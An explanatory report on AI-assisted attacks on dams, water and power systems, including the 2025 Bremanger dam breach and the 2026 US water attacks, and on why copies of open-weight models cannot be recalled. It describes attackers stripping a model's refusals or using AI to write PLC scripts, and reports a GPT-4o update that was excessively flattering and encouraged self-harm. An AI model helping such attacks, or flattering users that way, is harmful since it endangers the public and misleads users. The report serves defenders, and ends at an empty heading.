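# AI-run attacks on dams and utilities, and whether open-weight models can be shut down after misuse

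## Control systems, AI agents and open-weight models

Critical infrastructure means the services that a society cannot do without for long, such as water, power, dams, hospitals and telecommunications. These services depend on industrial control systems, the computers and devices that run pumps, valves, gates and turbines. An attacker who gains access to these systems can in principle do physical harm from a distance. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 1 December, describes "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI-driven tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations in the United States.

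Some of the AI models capable of such work are free to download. This has led to the worry that AI agents might carry out most of an attack on a dam, a waterworks or a power grid, and that it might then be impossible to take the model away from the people misusing it.

### How a utility runs its equipment

The smallest working part of a control system is a loop, which the US standards institute NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something physical, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and works out a correction, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor makes the correction. In a water tower, the sensor might read the level and the controller might start a pump whenever the level drops too low.

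The controller is very often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and switches equipment on or off according to a stored program. Operators watch the process and change set points on a screen called the human-machine interface. When equipment is spread over a wide area, as with water mains, pipelines and power lines, a control centre gathers readings from all the sites and sends commands back by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). The centre might collect data from each site every 5 or 60 seconds, and in between, the PLC on the site runs the local process by itself. A pumping station can therefore keep working when it loses its connection. For the same reason, if an intruder changes a PLC's program, the PLC will keep running the changed program after the intruder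 has left.

A utility has an office network for e-mail, billing and staff computers alongside its control network. The two were once largely separate, because control equipment ran on special hardware with its own protocols. Utilities have since moved to standard computers and network protocols, partly so that managers can see production figures and engineers can diagnose faults remotely. In one of NIST's example layouts, the office network connects to every control centre, and staff can connect to the field sites remotely for maintenance. Attackers could use any of these connections to get in. NIST recommends conventional defences: firewalls or one-way gateways between the networks, separate accounts for each, and more than a password for remote access.

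Fixing vulnerable control software takes a long time. Control equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five years for an office computer, and many older devices lack encryption, error logs or password protection. The supplier and the utility must both test a software fix, and the utility must then schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to install it. Because of these delays, an attacker can gain a good deal just by working faster.

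An intruder who gains access to a control system can change commands or alarm thresholds, stop operators from seeing what the system is doing, or send them false readings that hide the change or prompt the wrong action. Failures can also spread from one service to another. NIST describes a scenario in which a microwave link in a power company's control network fails, which takes a large generator offline, then a substation, and causes a blackout that could affect water treatment works.

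An attacker who controls the software may still not control the plant, because many sites have protections that no program can override. A relief valve opens when pressure passes a fixed value, whatever command the PLC sends, and a mechanical governor likewise limits a machine. Analog gauges still show the real pressure when the screen shows a false one. Staff can use hand-operated valves and physical breaker switches to work the equipment when the control system is down or under an attacker's control. Some PLCs also have a key switch, which NIST advises leaving in the "Run" position except when someone is programming the device.

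How much these protections help depends on the site. Manual operation requires staff, who may have to drive to a remote station and who react more slowly than an automatic controller. A relief valve protects against excess pressure but not against badly treated water. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically add a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors and controllers that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Traditionally, this system was not connected to the ordinary controls. Some newer designs combine the two, and NIST warns that a sophisticated attacker could then gain access to both.

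### AI agents and how much they decide

A language model on its own only returns text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools so it can pursue a goal over many steps by acting, reading the results and choosing its next action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent similarly and adds that it works "with little to no human oversight" and may delegate tasks to other agents.

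An agentic offensive framework is attack software that puts such agents to work on an intrusion. Intrusions fall into stages, each with its own steps, and human operators can spend hours or days on them, as IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* explains (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank). In a framework with several agents, one of them typically acts as coordinator. It breaks the goal into tasks, hands each task to an agent with suitable tools, reads what comes back and revises the plan. Since the agents can work side by side, one person can try many routes into many organisations at once. That is the change CISA describes. The frameworks it has seen, ARTEX among them, leave attackers' techniques and the weaknesses they aim at as they were, and add speed and scale. (The bulletin calls the agents "super intelligence (SI) agents", a grander label than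 its own description supports.)

The framework is separate from the model. It sends requests to a model and carries out what the model returns. Its user can connect it to a company's online service or to a model file on their own machine, so taking away one model may only make the user switch to another.

How much a person still decides varies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. An approver hears from it only when it fails or reaches a risky step. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, and that is all. (In an attack, the person holding the switch is the attacker.)

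At the low end of such a scale for intrusions, a person asks a chatbot for a script, reads it and runs it. Further up, a person picks the target and the agents choose the steps. At the top, a system conducts a whole campaign without meaningful human direction, about as well as today's leading criminal groups or state-affiliated attackers. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* tries to forecast this kind of system.

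Cases in the middle of that range are hard to label. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, has a usable rule, which is to judge a system by the authority it exercised in the incident rather than the maximum its maker advertises. It classes an incident with a coding agent from the company Replit as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a task that a user had given it. An intrusion in which a person names the target and agents do the rest would belong in the same class.

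The label "fully autonomous" also doesn't measure skill. The registry applies it to a bot that picked and published text from its monitored input with no human check. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, uses the phrase very differently. It repeats the view that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation, and one scale it reproduces reserves the term for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight.

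Attack tools tend to rank higher on these scales than defensive ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) used a scale from 0 to 3 and found that offensive systems were concentrated at level 3 and mostly ran without human approval, while the large majority of defensive systems were at levels 0 to 2. This is probably partly because mistakes do more harm to defenders. A defender's agent that shuts off the wrong machine at a waterworks causes the kind of disruption an attacker wants, while an attacker's agent that fails can usually try again.

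### Weights, and who controls a model in use

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and sufficiently powerful computers can run the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on a company's servers, and users reach the model over the internet. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, copy, alter and run its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to complete release of weights, data and code. It also notes that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training code and data.

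The options for responding to misuse depend on who holds four ordinary powers over the model. Open-weight models need two columns in the table, one for hosted use and one for downloaded copies, because many people use these models through a hosting company and never download them.

| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model, user's own computers | Open-weight model, run by a hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|
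| Log use | The developer or its host | Only the user | The hosting company |
| Refuse requests | The company, through training and through filters around the model | Nobody, beyond whatever refusal training the user leaves in place | The hosting company, through its own filters |
| Close accounts | The company | There is no account | The hosting company, though the user can move to another copy |
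| Update the model | The company, for everyone at once | The user, if they choose to | The hosting company, for its own customers |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the last row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded over three million times a month from the platform Hugging Face.

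Companies do not always use the powers shown in the table well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on a small set of examples) through the company's own service, and that a provider sees only a small part of what customers do with the output. Hosted weights could also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but anyone who obtained stolen weights would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model.

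Tse and colleagues write that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They acknowledge that this offers limited protection, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download. Their account has some credibility because Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, helped write it.

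Defenders can also use open-weight models outside the developer's control. A utility can run one on its own premises, adapt it to its own equipment and keep sensitive data away from outside companies, a benefit that the OECD stresses for critical sectors.

### Four meanings of "shutting a model down"

People who argue over whether anyone can shut a model down may have any of four things in mind.

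(1) Withdrawal ends a model's official distribution. The developer takes the file down, or platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub remove it. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

(2) Recall means deleting or disabling existing copies. It has to reach machines that belong to other people, many of them unknown to the developer.

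(3) Defenders can stop a single attack in progress by cutting off the affected part of the network and shutting down infected machines, while keeping the service going on backup equipment or by hand. They don't need to disable the model to do this. If the attack runs on a hosted model, the company hosting it can also close the attackers' account. These measures don't repair a PLC that the attackers have already reprogrammed.

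(4) Denying copies of a large model the computers and services they need makes them much less useful. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that an American ban could reach both the platforms that distribute weights and the cloud companies that rent out servers, but concedes that offshore facilities would be hard to reach. A copy running on an attacker's own hardware also escapes this measure.

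With a hosted model, the four are almost the same. Once the company stops serving the model, no copies are available elsewhere (barring theft), so attackers who relied on it have to find a replacement. With an open-weight model, someone may achieve the first without achieving any of the others.

The claim under test, which concerns sense 2 and only open-weight models, is that once people outside the developer's control hold copies of the weights, nobody can reliably delete or disable all of those copies. Bengio and colleagues say there is no way to roll back every existing copy. Casper and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that there is "no reliable way" to prevent people from using and sharing existing copies. Tse and colleagues use both "difficult or impossible" and the stronger claim of irreversibility. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*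 (2026) treats the inability to rescind access as one of five properties that distinguish open-weight models.

All four base the claim on how files get copied rather than on a count of failed recalls. The reasoning is good, but real attempts could still qualify it. Because the claim is about a "reliable" way to disable "all" copies, it would still hold if police seized one gang's servers and disabled some copies. It would also hold after a successful withdrawal, a blocked intrusion or a cloud company's refusal of service, since those belong to senses 1, 3 and 4.

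A counterexample would need a mechanism that works on machines the developer does not control, without their owners' help. Tse and colleagues mention one candidate, encrypted weights that run only after an authorised decryption step, but add that nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier model. Even if it worked, a model that needs its developer's permission to run would hardly count as open-weight in the usual sense.

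## An attack on a dam, and what happened at two real dams

A dam is an easy example of how a cyberattack could do physical harm, because it holds back a great weight of water and an operator can often move its gates from a screen. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a survey question about terrorists using advanced AI against civilians in the next decade or two, with "hydroelectric dams or nuclear power plants" among the possible targets. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues more generally that AI lowers the barriers to attacking critical infrastructure. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (November 2025) asked readers to imagine Chinese spies tampering with an American water system "with just a few clicks", and added that this was no longer hypothetical. The attack that prompted the article ran on Claude, a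 hosted model made by Anthropic.

The point about open weights comes from people writing about cyberattacks in general. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) discussed Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released as a free download. He wrote that if anyone wants to use it for a cyberattack, "nothing can stop you". He also argued that smaller, cheaper models can match the leading ones if they have a better harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and coordinates its work). If he is right, the cost of running the largest open-weight models limits misuse less than Tse and colleagues thought it would, even temporarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models. He called misuse for cyberattacks or biological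 attacks a secondary concern, and wrote that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", evidently meaning that nobody can recall the copies.

Together, these arguments lead to a scenario in which a small group downloads a capable model, removes its refusals, connects it to an agentic offensive framework and targets a dam. The agents break in and open the gates, and the river floods a town. Investigators identify the model but can't disable the copies, so the same group or another one can attack again.

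BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests that an attacker might prefer an AI-run attack to explosives because bombing a dam is an unambiguous act of war and few groups have the means to do it. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, risk teams at the British and American AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern.

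In the dam scenario a person supplies the aim, so the attack doesn't require an AI agent with aims of its own. Some sceptics object that agents have none, which may be a good answer to fears of an AI takeover. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), for example, quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who said the supposedly rogue agents of that summer "did exactly what they were trained to do". The weaker point in the story is the step from "nothing can stop you" to the flood. Schneier's remark is about who can run the model, but whether the attack works depends a great deal on the dam.

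### From the network to the water

To cause a flood, the attackers have to reach the control network, understand the plant, issue a harmful command, keep the operators from correcting it, and release enough water to cause physical harm.

AI agents probably help attackers most with getting into a dam's systems. They can go through stolen passwords and known software flaws faster than people can, and they can work on many sites at once. But a specialist quoted by Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that an agent can only use the privileges it obtains and the systems it can communicate with. The separate networks and accounts that NIST recommends therefore still work against it. If the gate controls have no outside connection, attackers need a person on the site or a compromised supplier, whatever AI model they have.

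Once inside, the intruder has to work out what the equipment does. Two dams may use the same PLC for different jobs, and a label such as "valve 2" gives little information. An agent can read manuals, drawings and stolen e-mails quickly and in any language. Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, passes on a warning that AI can make attackers better at compiling information and adapting their techniques. But the agent can't read what nobody wrote down, and drawings go out of date.

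Sending the command may be the easy part of the attack. If the intruder has access to an operator's screen, opening a valve can take one click, and AI adds almost nothing. If the attack requires a new program for a PLC, a model could help write it, and researchers have begun to measure how well models do this kind of work. In either case, the size of the valve's opening limits how much water can flow through it.

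For the attack to succeed, the operators must also stay unaware or unable to act until the water does damage. An agent could keep sending false readings and repeat its command whenever someone reversed it, which would tire a human intruder. But it could not stop a worker from closing the gate with a handwheel, or a neighbour from phoning to report that the stream is high.

The model can do very little at the last stage, because the height of the river depends on how much water the opening can pass, how much the channel can carry, and how much rain has fallen.

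### Bremanger, April 2025

On 7 April 2025, intruders opened a valve at the dam on Lake Risevatnet in Bremanger municipality, western Norway. According to SANS, a security training organisation, they reached the valve through a control panel on the web, and officials think they got past a weak password. The intruders didn't need an AI agent, and they hardly had to study the plant because the panel included a control for opening the valve.

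The valve ran fully open for four hours before anyone noticed. According to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), which cites Norwegian reporting, it released 497 litres per second more than the dam's required minimum flow, and officials said the riverbed could have handled up to 20,000.

At 497 litres per second, the extra water released over four hours (14,400 seconds) came to 7,156,800 litres, or about 7,160 cubic metres. Whittaker (2025), in *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for hijacking dam*, compared this to three Olympic swimming pools, which is about right. He also wrote of "millions of gallons", which slightly overstates the total of about 1.9 million US gallons.

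Flooding, however, depends more on the rate of flow than on the total released. The extra 497 litres per second was about 2.5% of the 20,000 the riverbed could carry. The release would have had to be about 40 times larger to fill the channel on its own, and the intruders had already opened the valve all the way. Leaving it open for a week would have drained far more from the lake without raising the river much further, since the water runs off downstream as fast as it arrives. The extra flow could have made the river overflow only if it had already been carrying about 19,500 litres per second, for instance after very heavy rain.

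A more capable attacker, such as an AI agent, might have found the panel sooner or hidden the change for longer, but the valve's width would still have limited how fast water could flow through it.

ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) records that the owner, Breivika Eiendom, found the problem on 7 April but did not report it until 10 April, when it told Norway's security authority, its water and energy directorate and its criminal police. The Norwegian Police Security Service (PST) confirmed its investigation on 13 August. According to Havtil, PST linked both this attack and a second, similar one on an unnamed Norwegian industrial system to a pro-Russian hacker collective. The Russian embassy reportedly denied involvement. The water had stopped long before anyone publicly named a culprit, because the valve could be closed without knowing who had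 opened it or with what software.

Hackread's *Norway Blames Pro-Russian Hackers for Dam Cyberattack* quotes PST's head, Beate Gangås, as saying that operations of this type aim "to influence and to cause fear and chaos". The alleged perpetrators reportedly posted a three-minute video on the messaging service Telegram on the day of the attack. If they wanted to cause fear, they achieved much of their aim, even though the dam mainly serves a fish farm and nobody was injured. An attack can therefore succeed without causing a flood, and AI agents could make small, alarming attacks of this kind more common.

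*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports experts' view that familiar security measures can largely control the risks. The Norwegian case also fits this view, since a strong password, or a panel that strangers couldn't reach, would have blocked the route the intruders apparently used. But someone has to take these measures at every small dam, because an attacker with many agents only has to find one site without them. Still, the easiest sites to enter probably don't hold back the most water, since owners and regulators have more reason to protect the sites that do.

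### Bowman Avenue, 2013

An intruder got into the control system of the Bowman Avenue Dam in Rye, New York, less than 30 miles north of Manhattan, but could not have moved its gate. American prosecutors say that Hamid Firoozi repeatedly entered the dam's SCADA system between 28 August and 18 September 2013. According to the official account repeated by Townhall (2016), he could see water levels, temperature and the status of the sluice gate. His access would normally have let him operate the gate remotely, but workers had manually disconnected it for maintenance. Route Fifty's *Feds Charge Iranian Hacker in Infiltration of N.Y. Dam's IT Systems* (2016) notes that he did not know this.

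So even after three weeks of access, he misunderstood the state of the plant. An agent reading the same screens would presumably have made the same mistake, although it might have found a maintenance schedule in someone's email. The episode offers defenders little reassurance, because the gate was out of action by luck and would have gone back into service when the work was done.

In March 2016 the United States announced charges against Firoozi and six other men. They worked for ITSec Team and Mersad, two Iranian security companies whose clients included the Iranian government and its Revolutionary Guard, according to SecurityWeek. Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, called the intrusion "a frightening new frontier in cybercrime" but acknowledged that it caused no actual harm. Fixing the system cost about $30,000, Mid-Hudson News (2016) reported. The charges came two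 and a half years after the intrusion, so they could punish or deter but could not have stopped an attack in progress.

### Which sites would be less forgiving

Another Norwegian dam, Braskereidfoss on the Glomma River, failed without being attacked. Operators run the unmanned hydroelectric site from a control centre in Lillehammer. On the night of 9 August 2023, during Storm Hans, the river rose and nobody opened the floodgates. Water went over the dam and into the power station, and the embankment, the section built of earth and rock, gave way.

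Hafslund Eco Vannkraft's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023) includes an independent inquiry by the engineering firm DNV, which found no technical fault behind the failure to open the gates. Staff had checked the site around midnight and moved on. Several alarms went off, but the operators missed them while dealing with emergencies elsewhere. The only safeguard against an overflow was an operator opening the gates, and no automatic system stepped in when that did not happen. The rising water also disabled the gate motors and the emergency generator, which made the mistake harder to correct.

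Braskereidfoss can pass 3,500 cubic metres per second by design, about 7,000 times the extra flow from the valve at Bremanger. Its gates stayed shut during a flood because they received no command to open, and the force of the river caused the damage. An attacker who cut off the operators' view of such a site during a flood would need far less skill to cause harm than the Bremanger intruders would have needed to flood their river, but would still have to wait for a storm.

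The owner's planned remedies include an emergency regulator for the gates, clearer water-level warnings and more control-room staff. These would help against an intruder as well as a storm, as long as the regulator does not depend on the network the intruder has entered.

Dams leave the least margin for error when they have large gates, little spare room in the channel, an embankment that erodes when water runs over it, remote operation with no independent backup, and people living just downstream. At a waterworks, a wrong chemical dose can reach customers through pipes that are working normally, so staff may have no visible warning such as a rising river. A power grid has to match supply and demand continuously, and a disturbance can spread far beyond the equipment the attacker controls.

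Even on a grid, an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, according to an estimate in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any grid cyberattack has caused so far. The paper examined two ways of doing this, by physically damaging critical equipment and by triggering and sustaining a cascading blackout. It found no single technical obstacle that AI would have to remove. The main constraint appeared to be operational, which is only partly reassuring because agentic frameworks are designed to coordinate many tasks at once. Smaller disruptions need much less. In July 2026 an intrusion shut down a British power plant for four days, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

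## The 2026 attacks on water systems and a power plant

Around the time of the British shutdown, intruders began locking the staff of small American waterworks out of their controllers. They hit many sites at once, as people fear AI agents might do, and within weeks US agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write tools for similar equipment. The evidence suggests that people attacked badly protected equipment and that AI made preparation easier for some of them. It does not point to a single campaign run by AI.

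### Two waves in July

Water systems had come under attack earlier in the year, during the US war with Iran. In April, attackers exploited PLCs made by Rockwell Automation at water and energy sites, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using "evolved" capabilities in AI-generated malware* (2026). *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, also lists a June attack on the utility Cal Water. In the last week of July, several towns in Minnesota and Michigan reported malware on the computers they use to monitor and adjust water quality, according to Davison's *Nation-state attackers target US water systems* (2026). In Minnesota alone, the attack involved the control equipment of 30 community water systems.

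The intruders changed passwords and reassigned network addresses, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Operators could no longer log in or manage the equipment remotely. In some towns the intruders also affected the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution, Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*. Dirty water can seep into pipes when pressure drops. Braham, Minnesota, was among the towns that turned to a backup supply or issued a boil-water notice while they looked for the cause. There is no evidence that the attacks made the water dangerous. CSIS gives much of the credit to local staff, who quickly switched to manual controls and backup capacity.

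A second wave followed shortly afterwards, but the public did not learn of it for months. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) describes how Dragos, an industrial control system security company, reconstructed it. In November, a self-described hacktivist group called the American Reckoning posted material online. Dragos judged the material genuine and found traces of new malware in it, which it named TURNTAG. The malware was aimed at a different type of industrial machine from the one targeted in the first wave.

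The attackers in this second wave went beyond locking operators out and changed settings to push equipment towards its operating limits. Operators notice a lockout at once, but they will notice changed settings only if they remember the old ones or have a record of them.

The campaign's known size grew over the following months, partly because sources were counting different things. CSIS counted at least 12 states and 100 municipalities. In late August, CISA gave the first federal figure, saying that more than 100 water and wastewater systems were targeted in July, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). The December research put the total at thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries. That total covers oil and gas and manufacturing as well as water, and a single waterworks can have many devices, so it doesn't mean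 thousands of utilities lost control of their plants.

The attackers seem to have skipped one stage that the dam scenario requires, understanding the plant. Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that they were trying to disable alarms and strain equipment "with little understanding of the processes behind them". Skipping this stage made the attacks easier, and it probably also kept the damage low. But an attacker who blindly changes settings on thousands of devices may eventually change one that matters a great deal. NPR reported that altering a safety setting could cause environmental accidents or explosions if no backup alerts the staff.

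### The British plant and the suspected link to Iran

Much less is known about the power plant. The Telegraph reported in August that Iran-backed hackers had broken into it and prompted a four-day shutdown, with no effect on Britain's wider power supply or generation. According to Sabin, the type of plant and the devices the hackers reached were still unknown late that month. It is therefore hard to tell whether the hackers stopped the plant themselves, which would show that they could control the process, or only alarmed its owner into stopping it to investigate. Four days without output is a real loss in either case.

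Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the American and British attacks, though that alone does not identify the group.

Most of the evidence for Iranian involvement comes from the first wave of attacks in the United States. The CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility for that wave. The claim is weak evidence on its own, since CSIS notes that Iranian groups use publicity to exaggerate what they have done. The pattern of past attacks is better evidence. CSIS lists earlier operations, mainly against water systems in Israel and the United States, and notes that the US government or industry reports attribute most of them to the CyberAv3ngers. It also treats the targeting of PLCs in the July attacks as a sign of Iranian involvement.

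*The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) reports that the CyberAv3ngers had targeted internet-exposed control systems at water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with Siemens on the findings. They are consistent with the power plant incident, but they don't establish that the group was responsible for it.

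The second wave is harder to attribute. Dragos calls the group behind it STRUVITE and does not link it to any state. Dragos sees some technical overlap with the CyberAv3ngers but treats the two groups as separate, with no clear connection so far.

As of 9 December, the US government had not accused anyone of the water attacks, although NPR found that most experts considered Iran the most likely culprit. The lack of an official accusation is weak evidence either way because, as CSIS points out, naming an attacker is a political decision as well as a technical one. CSIS suggests that President Trump, who blamed Democratic officials in Minnesota, may have wanted to protect negotiations with Iran. It also doubts whether Iran's leaders ordered the attacks, because the war had damaged their communications and spread authority among lower ranks.

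Accounts differ on how much planning went into the campaign. CSIS says the attacks were neither well planned nor sophisticated. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, also published by CSIS, says they took months to prepare. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), which summarises Unit 42's research, reports that the group spent 18 months renting and rotating more than 65 servers loaded with commercial engineering software. These accounts are compatible if the attackers prepared patiently and then attacked sites that were easy to enter.

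### What AI did, and what it didn't

CSIS attributes the July attacks to default passwords, internet-connected control equipment and missing login checks, and does not include AI among the causes. Unit 42's findings also point towards human operators. IntelFusions describes "hands-on-keyboard" interference, in which the intruders probably connected using engineers' standard software for programming PLCs. They needed no custom malware, and their traffic could have looked like maintenance work.

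None of this rules out the use of AI, because an attacker could ask a chatbot how a controller works and then operate the controller by hand, which would leave no trace of the chatbot at the waterworks.

The clearest evidence of AI use came on 19 August in advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The advisory describes attackers who use internet scanning services to find exposed Siemens PLCs. They have an AI model write scripts based on public information about these devices and their known flaws. They get in where the owner has left the default login settings or barely changed them. The scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, can then read and alter a PLC's memory, configuration and program.

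The agencies write that this is "not a theoretical risk", but they think the attackers are probably exploring their targets, testing scripts on particular PLC models and preparing for later disruption. A summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies do not connect the scripts to the lockouts in Minnesota. Sabin links them only loosely, saying that the same kind of device played a key role in the water attacks.

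Press coverage sometimes made the AI sound more independent than the agencies did. TechRadar wrote of AI systems "capable of chaining exploitations" to take control of PLCs, while the advisory describes people who find the targets and use AI to write and quickly revise the code. The agencies do tell defenders to look for connection patterns that suggest automated scripts rather than human operators, but such scripts only follow preset instructions and are not AI agents. The activity belongs near the bottom of the scale of autonomy described earlier, with the person who asks a chatbot for a script and runs it. The attackers may have used a coding agent to revise their scripts, but the agent would still have been writing a tool rather than running the intrusion.

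The evidence about TURNTAG is weaker. Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026) is an AI-drafted digest of another outlet's report, and it gives no detail to support its headline. It also ties the malware to Iran, which Dragos did not do in NPR's much fuller account. That account calls the malware "unsophisticated" and mentions AI only as a general trend. It is plausible that AI helped write TURNTAG, but the claim is too poorly supported to rely on heavily.

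Nobody has publicly named the model behind either the Siemens scripts or TURNTAG, so there is no way to tell whether it was hosted or open-weight. The summer's attacks are therefore not evidence either way on whether open-weight models are especially dangerous to utilities. Dragos did identify the AI used in a January intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, as Claude, a hosted model, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

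Shutting down a model would stop an AI agent that is running an attack, because the agent needs the model at every step, but it would not stop a script the model has already written. Even if a company had closed the attackers' account the next day, or someone had found a way to recall every copy of an open-weight model, the scripts would have kept working, and the attackers would only have been slower to revise them.

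Mueller told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before they could target it. The five agencies think AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time required.

How far this help goes is less certain. In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, analysts examined malware meant for desalination plants and found that its code for recognising industrial devices was "immature at best, incorrect at worst". They estimated that making the malware work would take months of research into water treatment and the particular victim, and probably a separate intrusion to collect information. They also regularly come across attempts to create industrial attack tools with language models. TURNTAG evidently worked better than ZionSiphon, but that was because its users only had to reach a device and change its settings.

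### What utilities can fix

The August advisory recommends only conventional security measures. The agencies advise utilities to list their PLCs, take them off the internet, install security fixes, set passwords, and limit which computers can program the devices. They also advise utilities to require more than a password for remote access and to monitor for unexpected changes. A utility can do all of this without knowing which AI model the attackers used, or whether they used one.

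A proper password blocks an intruder who relies on default settings, but it might have done nothing against TURNTAG, which let its users communicate directly with machines over the open internet without stolen credentials. Taking the controllers off the internet would have closed the route used in both July waves and the one the agencies describe for the Siemens scripts. Large-scale disruption now depends on "exposure, not skill", according to Pearson.

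A utility may not know that it has an exposed controller. Many of the PLCs attacked in July were connected directly to cellular modems, according to Slashdot's summary. Such a modem can bypass the office network and any firewall on it. The agencies add that outside contractors may have remote access that the owner doesn't realise is a risk. Someone has to check each site, which is a lot of work for a district with dozens of pumping stations.

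The agencies also advise comparing controllers with a trusted backup copy and checking whether anyone has altered their programs. With a record of the correct settings, staff could find quiet changes like those of the second wave without having to remember every value. According to IntelFusions, Unit 42's research found that the CyberAv3ngers' rented servers shared a digital certificate name. Utilities can search their records for that name, which should work until the group changes the certificate.

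### Why small utilities fall behind

In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky count about 450 large US water systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones, and 45,000 small ones that serve 3,300 people or fewer. Many of the small systems lack the money, staff and expertise for effective security. Kramer and colleagues write that about 80% of all US water systems lack even basic protections.

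In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require more by issuing a memo that interpreted existing regulations as covering water systems' cybersecurity. States and industry groups challenged the memo in court, much of the water sector opposed it, and the agency withdrew it. The EPA can still require risk assessments and emergency plans, and order a utility to deal with a critical flaw in an emergency. But it has no clear legal authority to impose broad security standards, and many small systems fall outside its regulatory reach.

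It is hard to know how much difference the memo would have made by July 2026. It might have led inspectors to find the exposed controllers and default passwords that the attackers used. But it would not have provided money to fix them, and a town with one part-time water operator needs help more than another obligation.

After the attacks, CISA, the FBI and the EPA issued free guidance. The administration started a pilot programme in Texas in which private security companies look for and fix utilities' weaknesses for free. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff introduced the Water Safety Shield Act, which would set tiered security standards and provide $600 million a year. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* (Jones, 2026) reported growing support for both stricter oversight and more money.

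Split evenly among some 50,000 systems, $600 million is about $12,000 each per year. That could be enough to replace an exposed modem or hire a specialist for a few days, but not to employ someone full-time. The money would go further if regional teams each looked after many small utilities. Kramer and colleagues also want hands-on help for small systems and stronger defences for large ones. They consider the existing efforts well intentioned but too limited to address the underlying causes. A researcher at the security company Qualys told Sabin that recent cuts to federal cybersecurity resources had left communities more vulnerable.

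### Is defence fast enough?

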